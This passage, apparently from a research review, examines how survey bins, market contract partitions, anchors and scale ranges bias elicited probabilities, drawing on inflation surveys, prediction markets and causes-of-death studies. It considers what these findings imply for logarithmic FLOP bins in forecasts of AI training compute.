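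Someone unsure how to divide up the possibilities could give a range, such as "between 15% and 50%", instead of one number. In the two studies of *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, Smithson asked untrained judges for a lower and an upper probability, and both bounds depended on the partition. When the suggested partition conflicted with the correct one, some judges widened their range to cover both answers, which at least shows the reader that there is a conflict. Smithson also needed a mixture of distributions to describe one of the effects, which fits the idea that people respond to a partition in different ways.

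### Trading on split and merged intervals

Markets are a harder test for the bias because a trader who notices that a price is too high can profit by selling, and the best-informed traders can have more influence than they would in an average of everyone's opinions. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) studied two experimental markets and two sets of existing market data in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*.

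In a laboratory experiment, 192 people traded claims on financial, sports and weather outcomes. The researchers divided the range of each outcome into four intervals, then merged the lowest two for one group of traders and the highest two for the other, so each group saw three intervals covering the same full range. A summary in The Journalist's Resource gives an example for the temperature in Münster, Germany. In the group with separate claims, the average price over the last three trades was 0.354 for 20 to 23.9°C and 0.496 for 24°C or more, a total of 0.85. The other group priced the single claim on 20°C or more at 0.707.

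Splitting an interval raised its total price by an average of 0.267 for financial outcomes, 0.229 for sports and 0.149 for weather. Because splitting changed the interval's share of the list from one third to two thirds, these gaps imply λ values of about 0.80, 0.69 and 0.45 in the linear model. These values are much higher than most from the wording experiments. One likely reason is that each interval was a separate item for sale, so traders couldn't overlook the partition. Another is that prices in a small market may all be too high, in which case the combined price of two claims would include the excess twice and the calculation would overstate λ.

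Each group of traders saw only one version, so they could not have removed the bias by comparing the two. Someone with access to both Münster markets could have bought the merged claim for 0.707, sold its two parts for a total of 0.85 and kept 0.143 whatever the temperature. Most real markets, like most survey forms, offer only one partition, so a trader needs an independent reason to think the prices are wrong.

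In the second experiment, 456 participants traded for several weeks on how many games four basketball teams would win in the NBA playoffs and how many goals four football teams would score in the World Cup. Even with this longer experience, their own probabilities added up to more for split intervals than for comparable merged intervals, by a median of 0.20 in the NBA markets and 0.15 in the World Cup markets. Participants therefore still held biased beliefs while trading, but because these figures are stated beliefs rather than prices, they don't measure how much of the bias trading removed.

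Professional traders took part in 153 existing markets on four economic statistics. According to Caltech, where Camerer worked, the traders included well-informed ones at major financial institutions. Their prices predicted the statistics adequately but leaned towards giving every interval the same probability. The researchers also examined 6.3 million starts in horse races from 1992 to 2001. Bettors generally overrate horses with little chance of winning, and they did so more in races with fewer runners. An ignorance prior predicts this because it gives each horse a 20% chance in a field of five but only 8% in a field of twelve.

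In these two datasets, nobody assigned the intervals or the number of runners at random. Traders in economic statistics might pay extra for unlikely outcomes as insurance, and races with few runners may attract different horses and bettors. Sonnemann and colleagues accept that a specialised theory could explain any one of their four results, but argue that no alternative explains all of them. That argument is persuasive evidence that the bias reaches market prices, but it is less useful for estimating the bias's size outside the laboratory, where several causes could be contributing at once. The dissertation *Do individual judgment biases diminish in markets?*, which analyses the laboratory, sports and economic markets, concludes that the bias can "exist and persist" despite competition and financial incentives.

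### Inflation contracts on Kalshi

Newer markets often divide a quantity by thresholds. On Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events, traders can buy separate contracts on whether monthly inflation will exceed 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4% and so on. In *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, Angelini (2026) calculates a probability for each bin by subtracting neighbouring prices. If "above 0.3%" costs 36 cents and "above 0.4%" costs 14 cents, the bin between them has a probability of 22%. Angelini did this up to seven times before each of 46 releases of headline inflation and 39 of core inflation, which excludes food and energy. A typical distribution had only four or five bins.

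A pull towards equal probabilities would draw each of these contracts towards a prior of 1/2, because each is a yes-or-no question. Suppose traders believe that inflation has a 70% chance of exceeding 0.2%, a 35% chance of exceeding 0.3% and a 10% chance of exceeding 0.4%. With λ = 0.1, the prices would be 68, 36.5 and 14 cents. The open-ended bin above 0.4% would then receive 14% instead of 10%, and the two middle bins would shrink. If the exchange sold the same four bins as separate contracts, each would have a prior of 1/4 and the top one would receive 11.5%. Threshold contracts may thus prevent extra splitting from inflating the middle of a distribution, while exaggerating the probabilities at its ends.

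Prices on Kalshi fit this pattern. Cheap contracts win far less often than buyers need to break even, while expensive ones win often enough for buyers to make a small profit. Partition dependence may be the cause, but buyers who are too optimistic about long shots could produce the same pattern regardless of the number of bins.

The derived distributions nevertheless help predict inflation. Their averages typically missed headline inflation by 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for a forecast that repeated the previous month's figure, and high prices for the upper bins tended to precede high inflation. The probabilities could still be biased towards equality, because even if every tail probability were a few points too high, the tails would be fatter before the riskier releases.

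Angelini also found that the market's distribution widened after a large surprise in the previous release. A surprise is a good reason to be less certain, but it could also make traders rely more on an ignorance prior, and the two explanations are hard to separate with a single set of thresholds. Angelini didn't set out to test partition dependence. A direct test would compare prices for the same inflation range when the exchange lists different numbers of contracts around it, ideally with randomly chosen thresholds.

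### Knowledge, confidence and money

Knowledge of a subject reduces the bias but doesn't always remove it. The mechanics in the fault-tree study knew about cars, and the traders in economic statistics knew about the economy, yet both groups showed the bias. Expertise in probability isn't enough to remove it either, as Fox and Clemen found with decision analysts.

*Between Ignorance and Truth* (See, Fox and Rottenstreich, 2006) reports experiments that controlled what participants knew. Participants watched a series of objects, such as coloured shapes, that appeared with different frequencies, and then judged how likely each feature was. Their answers fell between the frequency they had seen and an equal share for each possible value of the feature, so a colour's judged probability depended partly on how many colours there were. People who were more confident in what they had learned were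 less biased towards equal shares. But when the experimenters made the equal shares especially obvious, the bias was strong at every level of confidence. A form that prints all its bins side by side may well have the same effect.

Enke and Graeber measured confidence more directly, by asking people how sure they were that their own answer was the best one. Less confident people gave answers closer to the ignorance prior, both in abstract problems with known odds and in forecasts of economic variables. To test the cause, Enke and Graeber also changed the number of possible outcomes, which shifted the ignorance prior, and people's answers shifted with it. This is some of the best evidence that people's uncertainty about their own judgment causes the effect, rather than some other trait of unsure people.

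The effect of financial incentives on the bias is less clear. Fox and Rottenstreich's bettors had a chance of real winnings and seemed to show the bias, while Ding and Feldman's participants made the same choice for a fixed fee and did not. The original result came from 144 people and was borderline significant, so it is more likely that it was partly luck than that incentives strengthen the bias. In the laboratory markets, partition dependence persisted despite a financial incentive, but testing whether the incentive reduced it would require a comparison with unpaid traders in otherwise identical markets.

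Ding and Feldman suggest that financial judgments may follow different rules, because the replication failed only for the two questions about share prices. But in the laboratory markets, splitting had its largest effect on financial outcomes, which is evidence against this explanation. The wording of the share questions may instead have been too weak to change how people divided the possibilities. Under both wordings, 41% of participants gave IBM a probability between 0% and 8%, which suggests that many were already thinking of the index's 30 companies.

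Grouping can also affect choices that involve no probabilities, though the findings conflict. As Ding and Feldman recount, Fox and colleagues (2005) found that how experimenters sorted candy into bowls changed which kinds people took. Reichelson and colleagues (2017) could not reproduce this with children and adults, but Li and Feldman (2024) could. Feng and colleagues (2020) found that when job candidates were grouped by a characteristic, even experienced recruiters picked candidates who varied more on that characteristic.

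### From three intervals to many powers of ten

None of these experiments used logarithmic bins. The laboratory markets come closest, because they divided numerical ranges into explicit intervals. Moving from grid A to grid B in the previous section raised the share of bins above 10^32 FLOP from one in six to three in six. Splitting an interval in the markets raised the share by the same amount. If the linear model held with the same λ, the reported chance of exceeding 10^32 would rise by 15 to 27 percentage points. The wording experiments imply a rise of 1 to 16 points. These figures are extrapolations, and their wide range shows how little the existing studies constrain the size of the effect.

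The translation assumes that people count logarithmic bins the same way as linear ones. If a designer splits the bin from 10^30 to 10^32 at 10^31, someone who thinks in exponents sees two equal halves. But someone who thinks in ordinary numbers sees one piece with 9% of the range and another with 91%, and may treat the smaller one as negligible. Splitting could then have less effect than it does for temperatures. It could also have more effect, because few people have experience of 10^31 FLOP to set against an ignorance prior, while everyone in the Münster markets had some idea of the weather.

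Most of the events were also fairly likely. Average answers in the replication ranged from 18% to 67%, whereas forecasters often use logarithmic bins for tails they consider very unlikely. The linear model and Suleymanov's power model differ most on such tails, so these experiments provide little basis for choosing between them. The laboratory markets also left the outer limits of the scale unchanged, whereas adding bins above 10^32 extends them.

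## Survey experiments that shift and stretch the scale

Most experiments on splitting and merging bins keep the ends of the scale fixed, but moving the ends changes answers too. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985), in *Response Scales*, had people report their behaviour by picking one of several ranges, and found that shifting the ranges shifted the answers. Becker, Duersch and Eife report in *Measuring Inflation Expectations* that other teams have replicated the finding several times.

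Becker, Duersch and Eife wanted to know whether the same thing happens when people spread probability over bins. They started with a question about inflation over the next 12 months from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's household survey. The question has ten bins. Eight cover −12% to 12%, with an open-ended bin on either side. The four bins nearest zero are two percentage points wide, and the other closed bins are four points wide.

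The researchers then made 12 variants of the scale. Four moved the whole scale, four stretched or compressed it, and four split or merged the bins around zero. In December 2021, 1,301 Americans each saw one of the 13 scales, so about 100 people answered each one. Prices had risen by 7.2% over the previous year.

### Moving the centre

| Centre of the scale | Bins for deflation (out of ten) | Average forecast | Average probability of deflation |
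|---|---|---|---|
| −12% | 9 | −0.32% | 35.7% |
| −4% | 7 | 4.31% | 18.4% |
| 0% (original) | 5 | 5.56% | 9.3% |
| 4% | 3 | 6.59% | 5.9% |
| 12% | 1 | 8.15% | 3.0% |

Part of the drop in the average forecast to −0.32% comes from how the average was calculated. On the lowest scale the top bin was "0% or higher", so everyone who expected prices to rise had to use the same open-ended bin. To calculate averages, the researchers assumed that an open-ended bin was twice as wide as its neighbour, which made this one run from 0% to 8%. If they placed its probability at the midpoint, a person certain of 7% inflation would count as expecting 4%. The probability of deflation doesn't depend on this assumption, and it nearly quadrupled.

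Clemen and Ulu's linear model accounts for some of this. On the scale centred on 12%, deflation had one bin instead of five and lost 6.3 percentage points, which implies a λ of about 0.16. The scale centred on 4% gives almost the same value. But on the lowest scale, where deflation had four extra bins, its probability rose by 26 points, and that λ predicts a rise of only about 6. A higher fixed λ can't explain the difference, because deflation's five bins on the original scale received only 9.3%, so λ can't have been above 0.19 there.

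People may also prefer the middle of any scale, or take the middle as a hint about what the survey's designers expect. Some may simply have misread the form. The lowest scale had a bin that included 6% deflation, which someone looking for 6% inflation could have chosen by mistake.

If people had treated the scale as information about inflation, their later answers should have changed too. Right after filling in the bins, everyone said whether they expected inflation or deflation and then gave a single best guess. Neither answer differed significantly between the original scale and any of the four shifted ones. Most people seem to have adjusted their bin answers to the scale without changing what they expected, although a small effect on the later answers could have gone undetected in groups of 100.

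Moving the scale down by 12 points changed the average forecast more than moving it up by 12, which Becker, Duersch and Eife see as some evidence for learning. This evidence is weak because the lowest scale had almost no room for positive inflation.

### Stretching and compressing

For another four groups, the researchers multiplied every limit by the same number and kept the centre at zero. Uncertainty in the table is the standard deviation of a person's forecast, averaged over the group.

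| Limits multiplied by | Range of the closed bins | Average forecast | Average uncertainty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −3% to 3% | 2.61% | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | −6% to 6% | 4.55% | 1.84 |
| 1 (original) | −12% to 12% | 5.56% | 3.08 |
| 2 | −24% to 24% | 6.23% | 6.08 |
| 4 | −48% to 48% | 10.98% | 8.85 |

Doubling the width of the scale almost exactly doubled people's stated uncertainty. Quadrupling the width roughly tripled it, to 8.85 points according to the paper's table or 9.83 according to its text.

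The likely reason is that people used about six bins on average, however wide the bins were. Someone who expects inflation between 0% and 8% needs three bins on the original scale, two on the doubled scale and one on the quadrupled scale. If they fill in six bins on every scale, the bin widths largely determine how uncertain they look.

Wide bins make estimates of uncertainty cruder, but the effect of the scale is also visible in the raw probabilities. People gave a 68.5% probability to the range from −8% to 8% on the original scale, 61.2% on the doubled scale and 52.7% on the quadrupled scale.

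The compressed scales are harder to interpret because their closed bins ended below the inflation rate of the time. Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024), in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, reanalysed the averaged forecasts with a method that separates a change in location from a change in spread. On the doubled and quadrupled scales, greater spread made up over 90% of the difference from the original forecast. But on the scale compressed to a quarter, 63% of the difference was a downward move, which they trace to the bins cutting off high inflation. The scale centred on −12% also widened the averaged forecast more than it moved it. The stretched scales are therefore the cleanest evidence that bin width affects uncertainty.

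### Splitting and merging the central bins

The last four variants kept the outer limits at −12% and 12%. Splitting the bins around zero, for a total of 12, raised the probability of inflation between −2% and 2% from 13.0% to 17.3%. With 14 bins, it was 20.5%. Merging bins lowered the probability of inflation between −4% and 4% from 34.5% to 26.6% with eight bins, and between −8% and 8% from 68.5% to 58.9% with six. All of these changes were significant at the 5% level except the 12-bin result, which narrowly missed.

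The 12-, eight- and six-bin forms imply λ values of about 0.32, 0.53 and 0.36. These overlap with the values from the laboratory partition studies but are well above the ceiling of 0.19 for deflation on the original scale. People may leave bins empty if they think them impossible and even out their probabilities only among the rest, which could reconcile the estimates with the ceiling. Suleymanov's power model allows for this, but the linear model doesn't.

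The New York Fed's own scale has narrow bins near zero, which leads respondents to assign extra probability to low inflation. An economist could easily mistake this for public confidence that inflation will stay low.

### The German replication

In June 2022 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, included three of the scales in its monthly household survey: the original, the one centred on 4% and the one with 14 bins. More than 4,000 people answered, when inflation was again roughly 7%. Moving the centre to 4% multiplied the probability respondents gave to deflation by 0.52, compared with 0.63 in the United States. The 14-bin scale multiplied the probability they gave to inflation between −2% and 2% by 1.54, compared with 1.57. Similar results in two countries and two kinds of sample make it unlikely that the American results were a fluke.

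*Households’ Probabilistic Inflation Expectations in High-Inflation Regimes* (Becker, Duersch and colleagues, 2023) compares the same German answers on the original scale and the one centred on 4%. People gave their best guess before they saw any bins, and it averaged 8.1% in both groups. The forecasts calculated from the bins averaged 6.6% on the original scale and 7.2% on the shifted one. The correlation between a person's best guess and their bin forecast was 0.46 on the original scale and 0.63 on the shifted one.

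Moving a scale can make answers better. The original form had only two bins for inflation of 8% or more, so people who expected such rates could give little detail about them. When two forms produce different answers, at least one of them distorts people's beliefs, but the difference doesn't show which.

The new scale did more than give people room to express high expectations. The probability they assigned to inflation between 4% and 8%, around and just above the new centre, rose by 8 percentage points. Some of that came from lower rates and some, probably, from the range between 8% and 12%. A preference for the middle of the scale would explain a move down from that range, but better expression of high expectations wouldn't. The researchers also calculated that moving only the bin limits, with people's beliefs fixed, would change the average by at most 0.23 percentage points, about a third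 of the actual difference.

The reported probability rose less in the tail than in the centre. The shifted scale had two bins where the original had one, both for inflation of 4% to 8% and for inflation of 12% or more. The linear model predicts the same increase for both ranges, but the probability of 12% or more rose by only half a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. This is a single comparison on a linear scale, but it suggests that an extra bin adds less probability to a range that people consider unlikely.

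Some respondents also took part in the surveys a month earlier and a month later. When those who had seen the shifted scale returned to the original scale, their average forecast fell by nearly as much as it had risen. There were faint signs that the shifted inflation scale also affected a later question on house prices. People who had seen it put about 4 percentage points less probability in that question's top bin, perhaps because they noticed that the house-price scale was lower. Previous experience with the survey did not clearly change the effect of the new scale, although only 196 people were taking part for the first time.

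In *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales*, Becker, Duersch and colleagues (2025) report that shifting the scale towards households' current expectations improved their answers in two randomised experiments. Shifting the scale also makes a survey's results somewhat less comparable over time. In the 2026 journal version of the 13-scale study, Becker, Dürsch and Eife warn that density forecasts may produce spurious changes in reported uncertainty.

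Using the same form every year and subtracting one year's forecast from the next doesn't remove the pull towards the centre either. The pull depends on how far people's beliefs are from the centre, so it weakens as their beliefs approach the centre and reverses once they pass it.

### The same people with and without bins

In *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024) had the same people forecast inflation in three formats. They surveyed American households in November 2020, when US inflation was 1.2%. One format used the New York Fed's bins. In another, people named their own low, medium and high inflation rates and divided 100 points among them. In the third, they gave a single best guess.

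Respondents gave deflation an average probability of up to 33.5% with bins and 1.3% with scenarios. About 29% put some probability in all ten bins, including the one for deflation of 12% or more, a rate the United States saw in the recession of 1921. Average uncertainty, adjusted for outliers, was 4.0 percentage points with bins and 1.4 with scenarios.

The bin forecasts were also only weakly related to people's best guesses. If one person's best guess was a percentage point higher than another's, the first person's bin forecast was typically only 0.11 points higher, while their scenario forecast was 0.61 points higher.

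The scenario answers also had faults. About a quarter of people effectively named a single inflation rate, which makes them look completely certain. The averaged scenario forecast had roughly 40% of its probability above 14% inflation, which is hard to believe as a considered view in 2020. Boctor and colleagues left out anyone whose best guess was below −1%, so few people in the sample really expected deflation, which makes the 33.5% more striking.

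For unemployment, the ranges that people considered possible when given bins and when given scenarios overlapped by just under 60% on average, compared with 35% for inflation. Boctor and colleagues attribute the greater overlap partly to the unemployment bins, which covered more of the values that people had in mind.

None of these surveys can show what people truly believed. In *A choice-based approach to the measurement of inflation expectations*, Goldfayn-Frank, Kieren and Trautmann (2025) avoided this problem in a laboratory by having participants repeatedly draw positive and negative numbers from a distribution the researchers had chosen. Participants who then reported their beliefs in the New York Fed's bins greatly overestimated the chance of a negative number, while those who used the paper's proposed method, a chain of choices between two ranges, underestimated it. This is good evidence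 that bins can lead people to assign probability to outcomes they have little reason to expect.

### From percentage points to powers of ten

A logarithmic form is a linear scale of exponents, so the changes made in the inflation experiments can be applied directly to it. For example, a form might have eight closed bins, each one order of magnitude wide, covering 10^25 to 10^33 FLOP, with an open-ended bin on each side. The equivalent of the doubled inflation scale would keep the same centre and widen each closed bin to two orders of magnitude, so that the closed bins cover 10^21 to 10^37 FLOP.

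If forecasters reacted as the American households did, the standard deviation of their exponents would roughly double. For a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, increasing the standard deviation from one order of magnitude to two raises the top of the 90% interval from about 2,000 times the bottom to nearly 4 million times. The mean would rise too, but the median might not move, so anyone who looked only at medians would miss the change.

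Shifting the centre of the inflation scale up by 4 percentage points, a sixth of the range of the closed bins, raised the average forecast by 1.0 points in the United States and 0.6 in Germany. A FLOP form whose closed bins covered 24 orders of magnitude would span slightly more than Cotra's model. If its centre moved up by four orders of magnitude, the same response would raise the average exponent by 0.6 to 1.0, multiplying a typical forecast by between four and eleven.

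These examples illustrate what the household results would mean on a logarithmic scale, where no experiment described here has measured either effect. The true effects could be larger, because the form influenced even the forecasts of Americans who saw prices rising around them, and few people have comparable experience of FLOP. A wider bin may also be easier to overlook on a logarithmic form, where "10^29 to 10^30" and "10^29 to 10^31" differ by one digit.

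There are also reasons to expect smaller effects with logarithmic bins. Much of the distortion in the inflation surveys involved deflation, an unfamiliar idea that people can confuse with inflation, and a FLOP form has no negative half. People who work with powers of ten may have a good sense of how large a factor of 100 is. Many logarithmic forms also have bins of equal width, so they don't have narrow central bins that draw extra probability to the centre.

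The surveys suggest a trade-off that also applies to logarithmic forms. A narrow range forces people with high or low expectations into an open-ended bin, as happened to Germans who expected high inflation, but widening the range may also widen everyone else's forecasts. Metaculus' advice on setting a range is sensible for that reason, but a question writer must already have some idea of the answer to follow it.

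### Whether experts would do better

We may learn little about experts from household surveys, because experts know more about the subject and are more used to probabilities. Households find density forecasts difficult. Comerford's *Response Bias in Survey Measures of Expectations* used numeracy data and coherence tests for 117,000 respondents to the New York Fed's survey. It found a reporting bias in their density forecasts that was absent from their answers to a simple verbal question in the same survey. Boctor and colleagues found that people with higher incomes and more education tended to give more consistent answers across formats. Becker, Duersch and Eife themselves suggest that professional forecasters may be less susceptible than households.

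However, their own data give this idea little support. They checked whether education, financial literacy or knowledge of the Federal Reserve's inflation target changed the effect of the scale. Financial literacy made a significant difference on two of the twelve altered scales, and education and knowledge of the target each made one on a single scale. With about 100 people per scale, they could easily have missed a moderate protective effect. Boctor and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they had around 7,000 respondents, although better-educated people may simply answer long surveys more carefully.

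Evidence from professionals is more useful here. Becker, Duersch and Eife recount that Glas and Hartmann (2022) studied the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects density forecasts from economists. When the survey halved the width of its bins, the economists used only slightly more of them, and their stated uncertainty dropped noticeably. This wasn't a randomised experiment, and economic conditions may have changed at the same time. But the economists showed the same habit as the households, even though they forecast these quantities regularly and soon learn how well they did.

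Specialists in AI compute may know a great deal about chips and algorithms, but unlike professional inflation forecasters, they have never been able to check their forecasts of what transformative AI will require. Their knowledge should still make them less dependent on the survey form than households are, but the inflation surveys can't show by how much.

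## Experiments on anchors and ranges when answers span powers of ten

The inflation surveys measured errors in percentage points. That works badly for a quantity that varies a millionfold, because an error of 1,000 is enormous if the truth is 10 and trivial if it is 100,000. Ratios are more informative. A classic experiment used causes of death in the United States, for which official statistics give the right answers. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) covered 41 causes, from vitamin poisoning, which killed about one American a year, to all diseases combined, which killed about 1.7 million.

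### Two reference numbers

The researchers told one group of students that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and another group that electrocution killed 1,000. Both groups then estimated the annual deaths from the other 40 causes. The researchers dropped four people with extreme answers, leaving 39 in the first group and 31 in the second. They averaged the answers using geometric means, which are based on the average of the logarithms, so a few huge answers don't dominate the result.

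The group that saw 50,000 gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. For the 39 causes that the reference numbers did not describe, its estimates were on average 1.9 times as high, although the reference numbers differed by a factor of 50. The gap was widest for rare causes, averaging 3.7-fold for the eight rarest and 1.3-fold for the eight most common.

Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that anchoring explains the shift, but the shift wasn't necessarily a mistake. Both reference numbers were close to the official figures, and both told people something they didn't know. The first group put deaths from electrocution at 586, and the second put deaths from motor vehicles at about 34,000. The study also had no group without a reference number, so we can't tell from it which number moved people's estimates more.

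### A millionfold range on a flattened scale

The true death tolls spanned more than six orders of magnitude, but the average estimates spanned only 3.4 in the group that saw 50,000 and 3.8 in the other. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, so on a graph with logarithmic axes their estimates rose less steeply than the true tolls. For example, the first group's average estimates were 237 deaths from vitamin poisoning and about 81,000 from all diseases. Estimates switched from too high to too low at a true toll of about 800 in the first group and about 250 in the second.

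An earlier experiment in the same series found flattening in judged ratios too. The researchers showed 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, 106 pairs of causes of death, and asked which cause in each pair was more likely and by how many times. The instructions included, as a guide, a logarithmic scale marked with every power of ten from 1 to 1,000,000. On the line fitted to the students' answers, a true ratio of 102,000 corresponded to a judged ratio of only about 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the true ratio raised the judged ratio about 3.7-fold for students and fivefold for League members. The typical student was wrong by a factor of 22.5 and the typical League member by a factor of 17.6.

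When other students compared how often words appear in print, their judged ratios rose slightly more than tenfold for every tenfold increase in the true ratio, so large numbers alone don't cause the flattening. For the numbers of people in various occupations, judged ratios rose about sevenfold. People see far more words than deaths, so the flattening may reflect how little they know about deaths. Someone with no idea how many people botulism kills would be sensible to guess near the toll of a typical cause, and many such guesses would flatten the graph.

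Another possibility is that people's first answer anchored the rest. For the first pair of causes, students judged the ratio to be about 4 and League members 18, while the judged ratios for the first pairs of words and occupations were 116 and 265. The groups that started with larger ratios flattened less. But each group saw the questions in one fixed order, so this pattern could be a coincidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues also cite a 1971 study by Carroll, in which people's first estimates of word frequency correlated at 0.66 with the average of all their estimates. That could be because some people habitually give large numbers. Randomising the order of questions in a forecasting survey would separate the two explanations.

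The flattening is clear in the data, but researchers disagree about another finding from the same study, that people overestimate dramatic causes of death such as tornadoes and homicide because the news covers them so much. Pachur (2024) re-examined that finding in *The perception of dramatic risks: Biased media, but unbiased minds*.

If people flattened compute estimates as much as the students flattened ratios of deaths, they would judge two AI systems whose training requirements differed by six orders of magnitude to be about 3.4 orders of magnitude apart. Their density forecasts wouldn't necessarily be too narrow, because someone's best guesses for separate quantities can be too close together even when they are very uncertain about each one.

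### Measuring an anchor in ordinary numbers and in powers of ten

In most anchoring experiments, participants first say whether a quantity is higher or lower than a given number, the anchor, and then estimate that same quantity. *What have I just done?* describes an example in which people who first considered whether the Mississippi River is longer than 2,000 miles gave higher estimates of its length than people who first considered 70 miles.

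Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, turned this design into a measurement in 1995. A calibration group estimates each quantity without any anchor. The experimenters then set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates and show them to new participants. The anchoring index compares how far the answers moved with how far apart the anchors were:

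anchoring index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. If the quantity spans several orders of magnitude, an analyst can first take the logarithms of both anchors and both estimates. The causes-of-death estimates show how much this changes the index, although they fit the formula only loosely because they are geometric means and the reference numbers were for other causes.

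| Cause of death | Estimate after seeing 1,000 | Estimate after seeing 50,000 | Difference | Ratio | Index in ordinary numbers | Index in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 333 | 769 | 436 | 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Homicide | 3,691 | 8,441 | 4,750 | 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| All cancer | 43,772 | 47,523 | 3,751 | 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Homicide and cancer seem to have shifted by similar amounts in ordinary numbers, and asthma hardly at all. On a logarithmic scale, asthma shifted as much as homicide, and cancer barely moved. The average ratio of 1.9 across all 39 causes corresponds to a logarithmic index of 0.17.

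The choice of scale matters even more for compute. Suppose a forecaster who estimates 10^26 FLOP sees an anchor of 10^30 and moves 17% of the way towards it. On a linear scale, the new estimate is 1.7 × 10^29, less than one order of magnitude below the anchor. On a logarithmic scale, it is 10^26.7, about five times the original estimate. Jacowitz and Kahneman's other measure avoids this problem by converting each anchored estimate into its percentile in the calibration group, which is the same on either scale.

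Errors also need to be compared as ratios. *Anchoring and Adjustment* recounts an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which students quickly estimated the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the sequence start with 1 and 2,250 among those who saw it start with 8. The answer is 40,320, so the first median is too low by a factor of 79 and the second by a factor of 18. Subtraction obscures this gap, since the medians fall short by similar amounts, about 39,800 and 38,100. For a similar reason, *The Role of Context-Driven Response Bias on the Standard Anchoring Effect* uses orders of magnitude to report anchored answers to questions such as how many babies were born in Canada in the previous year.

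One of the more secure findings in psychology is that anchors move estimates. *Anchoring effect*, a guide to classroom demonstrations, recommends only 20 participants because the effect is so strong. These experiments don't show how strong it is when trained forecasters see an anchor of 10^23 or 10^41 FLOP.

### Whether the belief changes or only the scale

The cause of anchoring is much less certain. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) describes effortful adjustment as one of two leading theories. In this theory, people move away from the anchor step by step and stop at the first value that seems plausible. A forecaster who finds anything between 10^26 and 10^32 FLOP plausible would stop near 10^26 when starting from a low anchor and near 10^32 when starting from a high one. If this theory is right, anchors should have their largest effects on the very uncertain quantities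 for which people use logarithmic bins. The paper argues for a further cause, a reluctance to give answers that seem extreme.

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed the other theory, scale distortion, in 2012. They argue that an anchor changes how people use the response scale but not what they believe about the object. After someone has thought about 10^23 FLOP, 10^30 seems larger, so they choose a smaller number to express the same idea of "a huge amount of compute". The theory predicts that an anchor in FLOP should change answers in FLOP but not answers to related questions on another scale, such as the year in which such a system will arrive. When Frederick and Mochon compared answers on the anchored scale with related judgments on other scales, they found that the effect did not carry over. Their follow-up, *Anchoring in sequential judgments* (2013), examines when one judgment anchors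 the next and concludes that the necessary conditions are much more restrictive than some theories suggest and much less restrictive than others do.

*Anchoring without scale distortion* reports the main evidence against the scale distortion theory. Participants considered an anchor for an object, answered twelve questions involving other values on the same scale, and then estimated the original object. If anchors worked by distorting the scale, those other values should have distorted it again and hidden the first anchor's effect. But the original anchors still influenced the estimates, while the last number people considered before estimating had little effect. This is hard to reconcile with scale distortion as the only cause, although it doesn't rule out some distortion when the anchor is recent.

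Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, found that anchors had large effects on doctors' risk estimates but did not change their treatment choices. Making doctors accountable for their answers did not reduce the effect on their estimates. The choices may have stayed the same because the anchor altered only the number they gave, or because they would have chosen the same treatment at either level of risk.

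In the household inflation surveys, shifting the bins similarly changed people's density forecasts but did not clearly change their best guesses. In a compute forecast, a distorted answer makes the dates wrong even if the forecaster's belief hasn't changed, because an analyst converts the reported FLOP into dates. Asking forecasters for dates as well would help reveal the distortion.

### Range-frequency theory and Poulton's biases

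Anchoring theories concern single numbers, while the psychologist Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory concerns a whole set. It holds that people who sort things into categories compromise between two habits: dividing the range into equal parts, and using every category equally often. In its simplest form,

judgment = w × (position in the range) + (1 − w) × (position in the ranking)

where both positions run from 0 to 1 and w is the weight on the range.

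Suppose someone rates five training runs from "tiny" to "huge", and the runs used 10^22, 10^23, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^32 FLOP. In powers of ten, the 10^25 run is 30% of the way along the range, but it is 75% of the way up the ranking. If these two positions count equally, its rating is 52.5%, close to the middle of the scale. If the runs had instead used 10^22, 10^25, 10^30, 10^31 and 10^32 FLOP, the 10^25 run would still be 30% of the way along the range, but it would be only 25% of the way up the ranking because most of the other runs would be larger. Its rating would fall to 27.5%.

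The habit of using every category equally often resembles the ignorance prior, which is why O'Hagan used the name of Parducci's theory for partition dependence. But that theory is about rating many things, each assigned to one category. A forecaster spreads probability for a single quantity over several bins, so the theory applies only by analogy.

In a 1989 book on bias in quantifying judgments, Poulton sorted such effects into several named biases, three of which have direct counterparts on a form with order-of-magnitude bins.

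- Centring bias is the tendency to match the middle of one's answers to the middle of the response scale. At full strength, it would raise a forecast by four orders of magnitude whenever the centre of a FLOP form moved up by four.
- Range-equalising bias is the tendency to use the same share of the response scale whatever range it represents. The American households did this with their inflation bins, and forecasters might do the same with bins of one or two orders of magnitude.
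- Logarithmic response bias is the tendency to treat equal ratios as equal steps when numbers gain digits. Asked for a value halfway between 10^24 and 10^30 FLOP, someone might say 10^27 instead of about 5 × 10^29. On a logarithmic form this habit suits the layout.

Poulton's *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1994) also lists response contraction bias, or the regression effect, among the biases that investigators may introduce without realising it. This bias pulls answers towards the middle of the scale, which resembles the flattening in the causes-of-death estimates.

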